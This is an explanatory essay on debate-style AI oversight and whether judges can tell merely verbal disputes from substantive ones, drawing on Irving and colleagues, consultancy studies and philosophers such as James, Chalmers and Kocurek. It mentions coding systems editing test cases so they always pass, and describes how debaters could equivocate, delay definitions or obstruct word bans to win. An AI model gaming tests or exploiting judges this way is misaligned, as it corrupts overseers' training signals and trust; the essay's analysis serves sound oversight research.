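# Can debate between AI systems tell substantive disagreement from merely verbal disagreement?

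## What is debate-style oversight, and what is a verbal dispute?

In AI safety research, debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and decides which one won. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or as a reward for training the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

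Philosophers have long studied verbal disputes, which arise wholly because the parties differ over what a word means. Two people may agree on how tall a building is, how many rooms it has and who lives there, and still argue over whether it is a house or a villa. This matters for debate-style oversight because the basic rules of debate do little to stop two AI systems from arguing this way in front of a judge, whose verdict then rewards one of them for it.

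### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Much of the training that makes AI models behave well depends on people judging whether outputs are good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model is then trained to score highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

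Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, for the model to imitate. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can still recognise success. For a third group, a person cannot judge even a finished and explained answer, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader who doesn't understand the science has no good way to grade. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds that one question may need several kinds of expertise. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law.

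*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalizes the difficulty using a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ that encodes what people truly want and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Because people cannot compute $f$, they don't know how to train a model to compute it or how to check that a trained model does. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Automatic checks avoid the problem for some tasks, but not reliably. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions coding systems that edit the test cases so that they always pass, and notes that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a human has to verify the result anyway.

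### The debate game

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning. The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language for choosing the winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

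"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess and neither side expects to overturn. It never covers beaches, prices or the weather in February, because each debater makes its strongest argument, and any objection left out was presumably weaker than the ones raised. A debater who changes its answer partway through, say to Hawaii, concedes.

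In a debate of two moves, write $H(q,x,y)=1$ when the judge sides with Alice on question $q$ after her statement $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has a statement that survives every reply. Further moves add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". Irving and colleagues show that with enough of them, and with optimal play, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy, not as a forecast about real models and real judges.

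One of their illustrations shows why a false claim can be harder to defend than to expose. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to defend that figure by splitting the half again. For a range of a billion, about thirty halvings bring them to a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

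The whole proposal depends on a claim like "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, the authors hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions the consultant and decides when to stop. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half of the time and a wrong one the other half. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, with one unreliable model trying to satisfy a person who can't check it. Consultancy is also close to everyday AI use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's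 answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is. They prefer an open version, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chose.

### The man, the tree and the squirrel

The standard example of a verbal dispute comes from the American philosopher William James's lecture *What Pragmatism Means*, published in his book *Pragmatism* (1907). James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing fiercely about a squirrel. In their example, the squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man stands on the opposite side. The man runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel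 is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel?

The campers were evenly split and asked James to break the tie. Instead, he distinguished two meanings of "going round" the squirrel. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. James told the campers that once they made this distinction, they had nothing left to argue about.

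According to Chalmers in *Verbal Disputes*, a central mark of a verbal dispute is that the disagreement about the world goes away, or at least should, once the parties settle the question about language. He also warns that words sometimes matter a great deal. What counts as "murder" may be in some sense a verbal question, but the answer can still determine whether someone goes to prison. A dispute is *merely* verbal when nothing the parties care about depends on how they use the word, as with the squirrel. Philosophers disagree about the exact criteria. A substantive dispute remains after the parties have removed every difference over words.

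The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute or a substantive one. Suppose the campers all agreed that the man went round some animal, but half of them thought it was a mouse. They would still be arguing over "the man goes round the squirrel", but Chalmers would call their dispute substantive. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the two parties already agree about, so a developer cannot screen out verbal disputes just by reading the questions before the debates begin.

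The original argument can also be staged as a debate between two AI systems, with a judge who wasn't there. One argues that the man goes round the squirrel, and the other that he doesn't. The first says the man passed north, east, south and west of the squirrel. The second accepts this and adds that the man never got behind the squirrel, which the first accepts in turn. They could try the method that worked for the primes and cut the circuit in half, then in half again, asking each time where the man stood and which way the squirrel faced, but they would give the same answers at every level. They would find no false step because neither has said anything false about the movements. They disagree only about whether those movements count as "going round", and the judge will probably decide by whichever sense of the phrase came to mind first.

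Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, who assign the sides in advance, a debater would lower its score by saying, as James did, that both answers are right in their own sense. Each debater's score is $\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the final probability the judge gives to its answer. A debater who persuades the judge to give its answer 90% scores about −0.15, while one who makes James's point and leaves the judge at 50% scores −1. The judge's own score depends on the probability it gave to the correct answer, but in a verbal dispute there is no single correct answer until somebody chooses a sense.

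The original game has looser rules. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, and they want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows for ties. So a debater could open with James's distinction and might well win, since it is a good candidate for the most useful true thing to say about the squirrel. But a debater who first answered yes and drew the distinction later would seem to be changing its answer. Much of the outcome also depends on the judge. Some of the campers called James's speech a "shuffling evasion" and insisted that they meant plain English "round". A judge who thought as they did would prefer the debater who stuck to yes or no.

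Consultancy handles the squirrel case worse than debate in one respect. A consultant assigned to argue "yes" would describe the compass points and stop, and the judge might never learn that the phrase had another sense. In a debate, the judge at least hears about the other sense, although the opponent presents it as an objection rather than as a second meaning.

### Where meanings can come apart

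In the squirrel case, the debaters mean different things by the same words. A difference in meaning can also occur within one debater's argument, between the debaters and the judge, or between the people who wrote the judge's criterion (the standard the judge is to apply) and whoever applies it. Each of these damages a training signal in a different way.

When the debaters use a word in different senses, the verdict rewards one and punishes the other, even though their accounts of the events are equally accurate. If judges favour the two senses about equally, the result is noise, which wastes training but doesn't push the models toward either sense. If most judges share one sense, the models learn to use the word as the judges do, and a developer watching the win rates could mistake this for learning about the world.

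Debaters who use a word differently can also *agree* on a sentence, which is harder to notice than a quarrel. For example, both may say that the man went round the squirrel, when one means that he circled it and the other means that he saw it from every side. Debate relies on an opponent to object, and here the opponent has no objection. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system in which several models argue, and each lists its definitions as separate items that the others can attack. No assumption or piece of evidence may carry more confidence than the weakest definition it depends on. This makes the definitions visible, but each model still keeps its own list, and two models can be equally confident of two different definitions.

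A debater equivocates by using one word in two senses within a single argument. Suppose a debater argues that the man went round the squirrel, since he passed to the north, east, south and west of it; that anyone who goes round an animal sees it from every side; and that the man therefore saw the squirrel's back. Each premise is true in one of James's senses of "go round", but the conclusion is false. This is a worse problem for training than the campers' quarrel, because the judge may now endorse a falsehood about the world. Elasky and colleagues explain that this kind of error is worse than rejecting a right answer, because endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Equivocation also casts doubt on the claim that lies are easy to refute, because the opponent cannot point to a false sentence and must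 get the judge to notice that a word changed meaning between two sentences. This difficulty is one reason for interest in cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent.

The judge may understand a word differently from the debaters. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. They think the judge could still cope if the debaters narrowed their disagreement to one small inference, because a person can check that a conclusion follows from agreed premises without knowing what a "forgetful functor" is. They admit that this may leave readers uneasy. Familiar words may be riskier, because the judge is less likely to notice misunderstanding them. For example, two debaters might argue over whether a drug had a "significant" effect, using the word in the statistical sense of a result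 that chance would rarely produce. If the judge takes it to mean "large", the verdict will answer a different question from the one being debated. The debater hurt by the misreading has every reason to correct it, but may not notice it in time. An uncorrected misreading can also spread to other debates. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict human verdicts and letting those models judge most of the debates, and a model trained on the misreading would reproduce it.

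The criterion "the most useful true thing" also leaves open who it should be useful to, and for what. The people who wrote the instruction may have had an answer in mind that the people applying it never heard. Some terms have no settled meaning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that there is no shared rule for deciding what counts as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted to their own plans. Judges from the three companies could read the same debate over whether a system is AGI, agree on all the facts about it, and still reach different verdicts.

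*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training to keep an AI research assistant honest. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, and it lists as a key assumption that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. The exclusion helps, but one of the sample questions is still about what structure is "appropriate" for a piece of software, and somebody has to decide what that word covers. If the judges decide it differently from the developers, the error is unlikely to average out over many debates, though errors in a dispute like William James's squirrel example might. The error is in the same direction every time, and both debaters adapt to the judges' reading because it determines who gets the reward.

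## How do philosophers decide that a dispute is merely verbal?

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of a verbal dispute that a judge could use to check whether two debaters are only arguing over a word. Many of these definitions revise an earlier one that gave the wrong answer about some example. They mostly give the same answer in easy cases, but they give different answers when speakers are mistaken about their own language or don't believe what they are saying. An AI system told to argue for an assigned side can easily end up saying things it doesn't believe.

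### Definitions and propositions

The simplest test is to replace the disputed sentence with what each party means by it. As Chalmers states it, a dispute over a sentence $S$ is verbal if $S$ is equivalent by definition to $S_1$ for one party and to $S_2$ for the other, and the parties agree about whether $S_1$ and $S_2$ are true. The test works for the squirrel dispute because James supplied both definitions and the campers did not disagree about either of the resulting sentences.

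Chalmers thinks that a dispute which passes this test is nearly always verbal, but that many verbal disputes fail it. In one of his examples, Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, even though he lists the lungs and warm blood that led the naturalist Linnaeus to say it is not. The two men need not disagree about whales, because Ishmael uses "fish" for animals that resemble typical fish on the surface, while Linnaeus uses it for a scientific kind. But neither of them need have a clear definition of "fish", so there may be no $S_1$ and $S_2$ to compare.

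A second proposal compares propositions, the claims that sentences express. On this view, a dispute is verbal if and only if the sentence expresses $p$ for one party and a different proposition $q$ for the other, the first party asserts $p$, the second denies $q$, and both think that $p$ is true and $q$ is false. This definition suits disputes caused by ambiguous words. In an example from Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, Monet says that Bancroft went to the bank this morning, meaning a financial bank, and Riviera denies it, meaning a riverbank.

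The test of distinct propositions misses some verbal disputes, because speakers don't entirely control what their words mean. Chalmers imagines campers who intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community, where it has a single meaning. One camper then asserts the same proposition that the other denies, so one of them is wrong. Yet they agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and their argument seems just as pointless as the original. Chalmers calls a dispute "narrowly verbal" if it meets the test, and "broadly verbal" if it belongs to a wider class that includes disputes like this one.

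*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) quotes a similar case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Rolf has just watched a film with Burt Lancaster and Kirk Douglas and has mixed up the two actors. He says Douglas was menacing, but he is thinking of Lancaster. Scooter replies that Lancaster was the menacing one. They contradict each other about Douglas, although they agree about which man on the screen was menacing.

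Deference is probably normal in a debate between AI systems. A developer who asks a question in plain English presumably wants both debaters to use its words as English speakers do, so a definition that fails for deferring speakers is of limited use there.

### Imagined communities and disagreements about meaning

The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed a test that works even when speakers defer to their community about what words mean. He imagines one community where everybody talks as the first party does, and another where everybody talks as the second does. The dispute is verbal if the parties, interpreting both languages correctly, would agree that each side speaks the truth in its own language. If everybody in a community said "he went round it" whenever a man had passed to the north, east, south and west of something, the phrase would mean exactly that. The first camper would therefore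 be right in that community, and the second would be right in the other.

Chalmers objects that people can misuse a word without deferring to anyone. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false and believed it. One of them says "Sue lied", carelessly assuming that any false statement is a lie, but would take it back after a moment's reflection. This person has the ordinary concept of lying. A community of such people would have it too, and "Sue lied" would still be false there, so Hirsch's test appears to classify the dispute as non-verbal, even though the two people agree about everything Sue did.

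Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, argues that Hirsch was concerned with only a smaller group of disputes. Hirsch's main example is the argument among metaphysicians over whether a lasting object, such as a table, has parts that each exist at only one time. He holds that every sentence in one side's language has a counterpart in the other's that is true in exactly the same situations, so both languages describe the world equally well. Most misunderstandings don't involve two languages that match in this way.

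On Chalmers's own account, a dispute over $S$ is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression $T$ in $S$, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. "In virtue of" is meant to require that the disagreement about $T$ explain the dispute, not merely cause it. If an argument about a word made two people dislike each other, and they then quarrelled about politics out of spite, the second quarrel would not be verbal. The account covers Sue, the whale and the deferring campers. It also correctly implies that the dispute over the guilt of O.J. Simpson, the American football star whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of murdering his ex-wife and her friend, is not verbal. People who disagree about his guilt would list different people as murderers, but they mean the same thing by "murderer".

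Cohnitz has two objections to Chalmers's account. First, it seems to require speakers to have at least tacit beliefs about what their words mean, but young children use words competently before they have the concepts to form such beliefs. Second, it is hard to say which belief a confused speaker has got wrong, since someone who misuses "billion" presumably still believes that "billion" means billion. Chalmers himself raises a case where his definition may count too many disputes as verbal. Some logicians deny that every claim of the form "P or not P" is true, arguably because they disagree with their colleagues about what "not" expresses. The definition would then make a serious dispute in logic verbal. Chalmers suggests that the dispute might not count as verbal after all, because these logicians disagree about which meanings are possible as well as about which one people use.

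Chalmers also admits that the disagreement about which cases count as going round might explain the disagreement about what the phrase means, rather than the reverse. He therefore offers a rougher version, on which a dispute about $S$ is verbal if the parties would, if reasonable, agree about $S$ once they agreed about the meaning of $T$. Cohnitz thinks this is closer to the truth, but points out that it goes wrong for people who don't mean what they say. Two actors performing a quarrel already agree about $S$, so they would still agree about it if they agreed about the meaning of $T$, and their performance counts as a verbal dispute. Likewise, if two copies of an AI model both have the right answer and a developer has told one of them to defend the wrong one, their debate would count as verbal even when the question is one of plain fact.

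### What the speakers are trying to say

Other philosophers look at what the speakers are doing in the conversation. Carrie Jenkins defines a merely verbal dispute as one in which the parties are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute but do not disagree about its subject matter, and only seem to disagree because they use some piece of language differently.

Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that Jenkins gives no way to identify the subject matter of a dispute. In Miller's example, Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan replies that it was 69.8%. Both figures are correct, because Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan means the Hawaiian one. We can easily call this a verbal dispute once we know which primary each of them had in mind, but Jenkins's definition doesn't include checking for that.

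Cohnitz thinks Jenkins's definition also covers too much. According to some historians, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W.V. Quine agreed that we find out what exists by consulting our best scientific theory, and differed only over whether to call this "ontology". If both men knew that they agreed, only their readers were misled. Cohnitz would not call this a verbal dispute, because neither man felt any disagreement. I think it should count as one for debate-style oversight, because the judge is in the position of those readers and can reach the wrong verdict even if both debaters know that they agree.

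Balcerak Jackson defines a dispute as merely verbal when there is no question to which the parties offer conflicting answers. In a dispute about free will, for example, one person may be asking whether people can act in ways that the laws of nature do not determine, and the other whether people can deliberate and act on the result. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, suggests checking whether there are two questions by asking whether someone who accepts one answer can consistently accept or reject the other. They can in this example, so by this test the two people are asking different questions.

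But we can easily find a question that both parties seem to be answering. In one of Kocurek's examples, Yahya says that Pluto is a planet, and Nadia denies it because of the definition astronomers adopted in 2006. They know the same facts about Pluto, yet they give conflicting answers to "Is Pluto a planet?" The account works only if we first split that into two questions, one for each person's meaning of "planet". Debate makes this problem worse, because both debaters are given the same question in the same words.

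Some philosophers define verbal disputes directly by speaker's meaning, which is what a speaker intends to convey by a word. On Inga Vermeulen's account, one party utters a sentence and the other utters its negation, but what each means does not conflict with what the other means or believes. Each wrongly thinks the other is denying what he or she meant. In Knoll's example, Anna, a German speaker who has muddled her English number words, says "One billion is $10^6$," and Ben says that it isn't. Anna means a million, and both know how many zeros a million and a billion have. Knoll counts the dispute as merely verbal because Anna and Ben have no relevant disagreement and misunderstand each other as a result of using a key expression, "billion," with different speaker's meanings.

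Miller points out that Aidan and Evan don't fit Vermeulen's definition, since they never utter a sentence and its negation. Knoll's wording avoids this problem, but "what a speaker intends to convey" is ambiguous. Kocurek imagines Greta, who is learning English and thinks that "grass" means snow. When she says "Grass is white", she has snow in mind, but she also intends to use the word as English speakers do, and in that sense she means that grass is white. Likewise, the deferring campers mean different things only if we go by what each has in mind.

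Miller's own account uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea of common ground. A claim is common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, believes that the others accept it, and so on. A dispute is merely verbal when what each party asserts is already common ground, but the parties fail to notice because they use language differently. They must also be sincere and not be trying to argue about language itself.

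Miller's account suits debaters who have been assigned a side better than Jenkins's does. Jenkins ties sincerity to belief, so a devil's advocate cannot have a merely verbal dispute, only something that would be one if the speaker were sincere. Miller requires only that the speaker accept the claim for the sake of the conversation, as a teacher might when defending a theory in class that he rejects in his own work. But Stalnaker's definition of common ground requires more than shared knowledge. Two strangers could each know both of Sanders's results without knowing that the other did. They would talk past each other just as Aidan and Evan do, although the results would not be common ground.

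### Where the accounts disagree

These are the verdicts on five cases, where "yes" means the dispute is verbal. In the whale case, I assume that Ishmael understands how Linnaeus uses "fish", as he seems to in the novel. For Jenkins and Balcerak Jackson, I take each dispute to be about the movements, animals or numbers, not the words.

| Account | The squirrel | The squirrel, with deferring speakers | The whale as a fish | "Billion" | Is O.J. Simpson a murderer? |
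|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional equivalence | Yes | Yes, by each camper's own definition | No, for lack of definitions | Yes, by each speaker's own definition | No |
| Distinct propositions | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hirsch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jenkins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balcerak Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
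| Vermeulen | Yes | Yes, by what each has in mind | No, since Ishmael is not confused | Yes | No |
| Knoll | Yes | Yes, by what each has in mind | No, since Ishmael is not confused | Yes | No |
| Miller | Yes | Yes, by what each has in mind | No, since Ishmael is not confused | Yes, by what each has in mind | No |
| Do the accounts agree? | Nearly | No | No | No | Yes |

The one "unclear" is there because Chalmers doubts that even James's campers clearly expressed different propositions.

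Kocurek gives a reason for the trouble with deferring speakers. He calls a speaker's decision about how to interpret words a "semantic plan", and a plan can be conditional, such as "use 'planet' however the astronomers do". Suppose Yahya and Nadia both follow that plan but disagree about what the astronomers decided. Their dispute is verbal if we compare the interpretations they end up with, but factual if we compare their plans, because they have the same plan and one of them is wrong about the astronomers. Kocurek sees no need to choose between these. A judge still has a practical reason to notice the difference, since somebody can look up what the astronomers decided but not which of James's two senses the campers ought to have had in mind.

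The accounts also disagree about the whale dispute because the definitions of Vermeulen, Knoll and Miller require a misunderstanding and the others, as worded, do not. Ishmael and Linnaeus don't really disagree about whales, but Ishmael is not talking past anyone, because he knows what Linnaeus means. Becker, in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, holds that "talking past each other" and "not really disagreeing" can each occur without the other. Becker concludes that the philosophers' own argument over how to define verbal disputes is partly verbal, because different people use "verbal dispute" for different things. Philosophers also use "merely verbal" in different ways. Kocurek uses it for disputes that come from confusion, whereas Chalmers uses it for disputes in which nothing important depends on how the parties use the word.

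I think "not really disagreeing" is the more useful notion for debate, because two debaters who understand each other completely may keep arguing over a word to win.

### Partly verbal disputes and verbal agreement

Many disputes are about a word and also about something else. Kocurek gives a precise way to sort them, by asking what would happen if each speaker took over the other's interpretation. In the simplest case, let $B_1$ be the set of possible situations that fit the first speaker's beliefs, and $i_1$ her interpretation of the words. Write $[\varphi]^{i}$ for the situations in which the sentence $\varphi$ is true on interpretation $i$. She accepts $\varphi$ if $B_1 \subseteq [\varphi]^{i_1}$, and the second speaker rejects it if $B_2 \cap [\varphi]^{i_2} = \varnothing$. Their disagreement is wholly verbal if

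$$B_1 \not\subseteq [\varphi]^{i_2} \quad \text{and} \quad B_2 \cap [\varphi]^{i_1} \neq \varnothing.$$

Suppose a woman accepts a sentence that a man rejects. Their disagreement is wholly verbal if she would no longer accept the sentence on his interpretation and he would no longer reject it on hers. It is wholly factual if she would still accept the sentence on his interpretation and he would still reject it on hers. In all other cases it is partly verbal.

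For example, suppose one camper uses the compass sense of "go round" and believes that the man made a full circuit. Another uses the sense in which the man must pass the squirrel's front, sides and back, and believes that he gave up halfway. If the first camper adopted the second camper's sense, she would stop saying that the man went round the squirrel. If the second adopted the first camper's sense, he would still deny it because half a circuit isn't enough, so the dispute is partly verbal.

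A judge could mishandle the dispute by calling it verbal and stopping there, without finding out whether the man finished the circuit. The judge could also mistakenly treat it as purely factual and establish that he did finish, but the second camper would still answer no.

Verbal agreement is the reverse problem. In Koch's example, two prime ministers discuss recent events in a third country. One says that the events demand "a strong signal", meaning economic benefits, and the other agrees, meaning sanctions. On Koch's definition, two parties have a merely verbal agreement over a sentence when the first uses it to assert $p$, the second thinks the first is asserting $q$, and the second believes $q$ but does not believe $p$. In the strong version, the second party believes $p$ is false. The strong version seems better for a judge, because people often understand a word slightly differently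 and the weaker version could pick out many harmless differences.

Two parties can agree merely verbally even if the first doesn't believe what he or she asserts. Koch imagines a defence lawyer who says that there were no "bi-weekly" meetings between the defendant and the victim. The lawyer means twice a week and has no idea whether the claim is true. A listener who takes "bi-weekly" to mean every other week, and agrees, has agreed to a different claim from the one the lawyer made. So debaters with assigned sides can also fall into verbal agreement.

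Koch also explains why people tend not to notice merely verbal agreements. Colleagues who think they disagree about how often to meet will keep talking, and have a fair chance of discovering that they understand "bi-weekly" differently. If they think they agree, one of them books the rooms, and they discover the misunderstanding only when the other doesn't turn up. Koch doesn't claim that verbal agreements do more harm overall than verbal disagreements, but a debate may well end before anyone discovers one.

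### Sider's nonsubstantive questions

The philosopher Ted Sider has a technical notion of a nonsubstantive question that is easy to confuse with that of a merely verbal dispute. For Sider, a yes-or-no question is nonsubstantive if it contains an expression with several candidate meanings, each opposing answer is true on one of them, and no candidate matches the objective structure of the world ("carves at the joints") better than the rest. Knoll's example is "Is the pope a bachelor?" The pope is a bachelor if the word means an unmarried adult man, but not if a bachelor must also be eligible to marry. Both meanings roughly fit how people use the word, and neither seems to match a deeper division in nature. "Fool" is not a candidate meaning, because nobody uses "bachelor" that way. "Was Kant a bachelor?" is substantive, because the answer is yes on either meaning.

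Knoll shows that whether a question is nonsubstantive has no logical connection with whether people are talking past each other. Suppose Ada says that the pope is a bachelor and Bertie says that he isn't. If both know that he is unmarried and barred from marrying, but they use "bachelor" in different senses without realising it, their dispute is merely verbal and the question is nonsubstantive. If both use "bachelor" to mean an unmarried man, and Bertie believes that the pope has a wife, they really disagree, but the question is still nonsubstantive. Anna and Ben's dispute over "billion" is merely verbal, even though the two are answering substantive questions and number words are about as precise as words can be.

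Sider's notion concerns the meanings a word could have had, given how a community uses it, while whether two people are talking past each other depends on what those two people intend. Still, two people are somewhat more likely to be using a word differently if it has several equally good meanings, and if competent speakers do use it differently, that is a weak sign that it has several good meanings.

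A developer could look for Sider's nonsubstantive questions before any debate takes place, because the candidate meanings don't depend on who the debaters are. Removing "Is the pope a bachelor?" from a set of questions would probably prevent some verbal disputes. But it wouldn't help with debaters like Anna and Ben, and it would also remove the debate in which Bertie was wrong about the pope's wife. The developer would also need to decide which meanings are equally good. Knoll drops Sider's idea of natural joints and lets the standard vary with the purpose, so two meanings might be equally good for a scientist but not for a lawyer.

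### What a judge would have to observe

Definitional equivalence requires the least information. The judge needs a definition from each debater and needs to know whether each accepts the sentence that results from substituting the other's definition. All of this can appear in a transcript if the judge can ask for it. But a debater's stated definition may not match how it uses the word. Cohnitz gives the example of two people who share the ordinary meaning of "bachelor" but define it differently, because one explicitly believes that it covers all men and the other that it covers all unmarried people. A debater trying to win also has a motive to delay choosing its definition until it knows which one would help.

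To apply the test of distinct propositions, a judge has to know what the disputed word expresses for each debater. When the debaters defer to ordinary usage, that depends on how a whole linguistic community uses the word. The judge can't learn this from the debate, however carefully they read it, but might learn it from a dictionary.

Hirsch's test requires a record of how each debater would apply the word across many cases, and a correct theory of interpretation. No transcript of a single debate contains that. A developer could come closer with AI systems than with people by running many copies of each debater on a long list of examples. But if one model plays both sides, its copies will presumably all use the word the same way when they are not debating. The difference between the debaters would then come from their assigned sides, and the test would miss it.

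On Chalmers's account, the judge must know why the debaters disagree, but a transcript shows only that they disagree. His rougher version looks easier to apply, because the judge can stipulate a meaning for the disputed word and see whether the argument continues. This would be good evidence if the debaters wanted to settle the question. But debaters competing for a reward may keep arguing anyway, or find something new to disagree about, so a continuing argument isn't reliable evidence that the dispute was substantive. The same incentive is a problem for the method of elimination, which bans the word.

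To apply Jenkins's account, a judge has to know whether the debaters are sincere, which the transcript doesn't show and which assigning sides makes doubtful from the start. On Balcerak Jackson's account, the judge has to work out which question each debater is really answering, and the transcript may contain clues. According to Koch, a speaker may mean something unexpected by a claim if they draw puzzling inferences from it or cite evidence for it that seems irrelevant. If one debater keeps mentioning compass points and the other the squirrel's belly, they are probably answering different questions.

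A judge using the accounts of Vermeulen and Knoll, which depend on the speakers' intentions, can do no better than rely on the same clues. A debater can say what it meant, but the judge cannot independently check this, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to have such an intention. Cohnitz describes a harder case, in which the speakers differ over a concept so basic that neither can express the other's. He borrows an example from Chalmers in which there are two apples on a table. Humans count two objects, and Martians count three because they consider the pair an object too. They could agree to speak of "human objects" and "Martian objects" and still insist that there are really two, or really three. Cohnitz thinks they are talking past each other, but nothing they said would let a judge tell this apart from a real disagreement.

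Miller's account is easier to apply to a transcript than these, because it depends on what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation, and debaters can state that. A judge could ask each debater to list which of the opponent's claims it accepts. If the lists covered everything except the disputed sentence, that would be good evidence that the dispute was about a word. However, a debater may accept a claim that it has misunderstood. In Koch's terms, the common ground would then be smaller than it looked, and the judge would have mistaken a verbal agreement for a real one.

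## Does banning the disputed word show what the parties disagree about?

Most definitions of a verbal dispute require a judge to know things that a transcript doesn't contain, such as what each debater intends or how a whole community speaks. Chalmers also proposes a practical test, the method of elimination, which requires the judge to know much less. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to say what they still disagree about. If they can, their dispute was at least partly about something other than the word, and if they can't, it was probably about the word.

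A judge could ban the disputed word in the middle of a debate between two AI systems. The ban should work well for ordinary technical terms, but it works badly for a few very basic words, such as "ought". A debater who cares only about winning can also obstruct it in several ways.

### The method of elimination

Suppose two people dispute a sentence $S$, and somebody suspects that they use a term $T$ in it differently. Chalmers proposes banning $T$ and having the parties look for a sentence $S'$, in the remaining vocabulary, that they disagree about in a way that is not verbal. Their disagreement about $S'$ must also be part of the dispute over $S$. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a closely related substantive dispute. If no such sentence exists, the dispute was wholly verbal, with an exception for disputes over very basic words.

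If the word "murderer" is banned, people who disagree about O.J. Simpson's guilt can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet have trouble finding anything left to disagree about once they can't use the word "planet". The replacement sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the original, since slashing somebody's neck is not the definition of murder. The method can therefore be applied to Ishmael and Linnaeus, who disagree about whether whales are fish, without either of them having to define "fish".

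Often the parties find a new sentence but can't tell whether their disagreement about it is verbal too. They then repeat the procedure, banning the suspicious word in the new sentence. Chalmers suggests saving time by banning undisputed synonyms from the start. He also rules out *mentioning* the banned word, because otherwise the parties could go on arguing about, for example, what "planet" means.

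Two people who disagree about Pluto may also disagree about the weather, without the second disagreement being part of the first. Ideally, the parties disagree about $S$ at least partly because they disagree about $S'$. For practical use, Chalmers offers a counterfactual test. If the parties came to agree that $S'$ is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that $S$ is true, and if they came to agree that $S'$ is false, they would, if reasonable, agree that $S$ is false. The disagreement about the knife passes this test, but a disagreement about the weather does not.

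Chalmers adds that a disagreement isn't part of the original dispute if settling it helps only by teaching the parties how to use the disputed word. Suppose two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet let the president of an astronomical society decide what "planet" means, but disagree about who the president is. Settling that would bring them to agree about Pluto, but only by teaching them how to use "planet", so their disagreement about the president isn't part of the dispute about Pluto.

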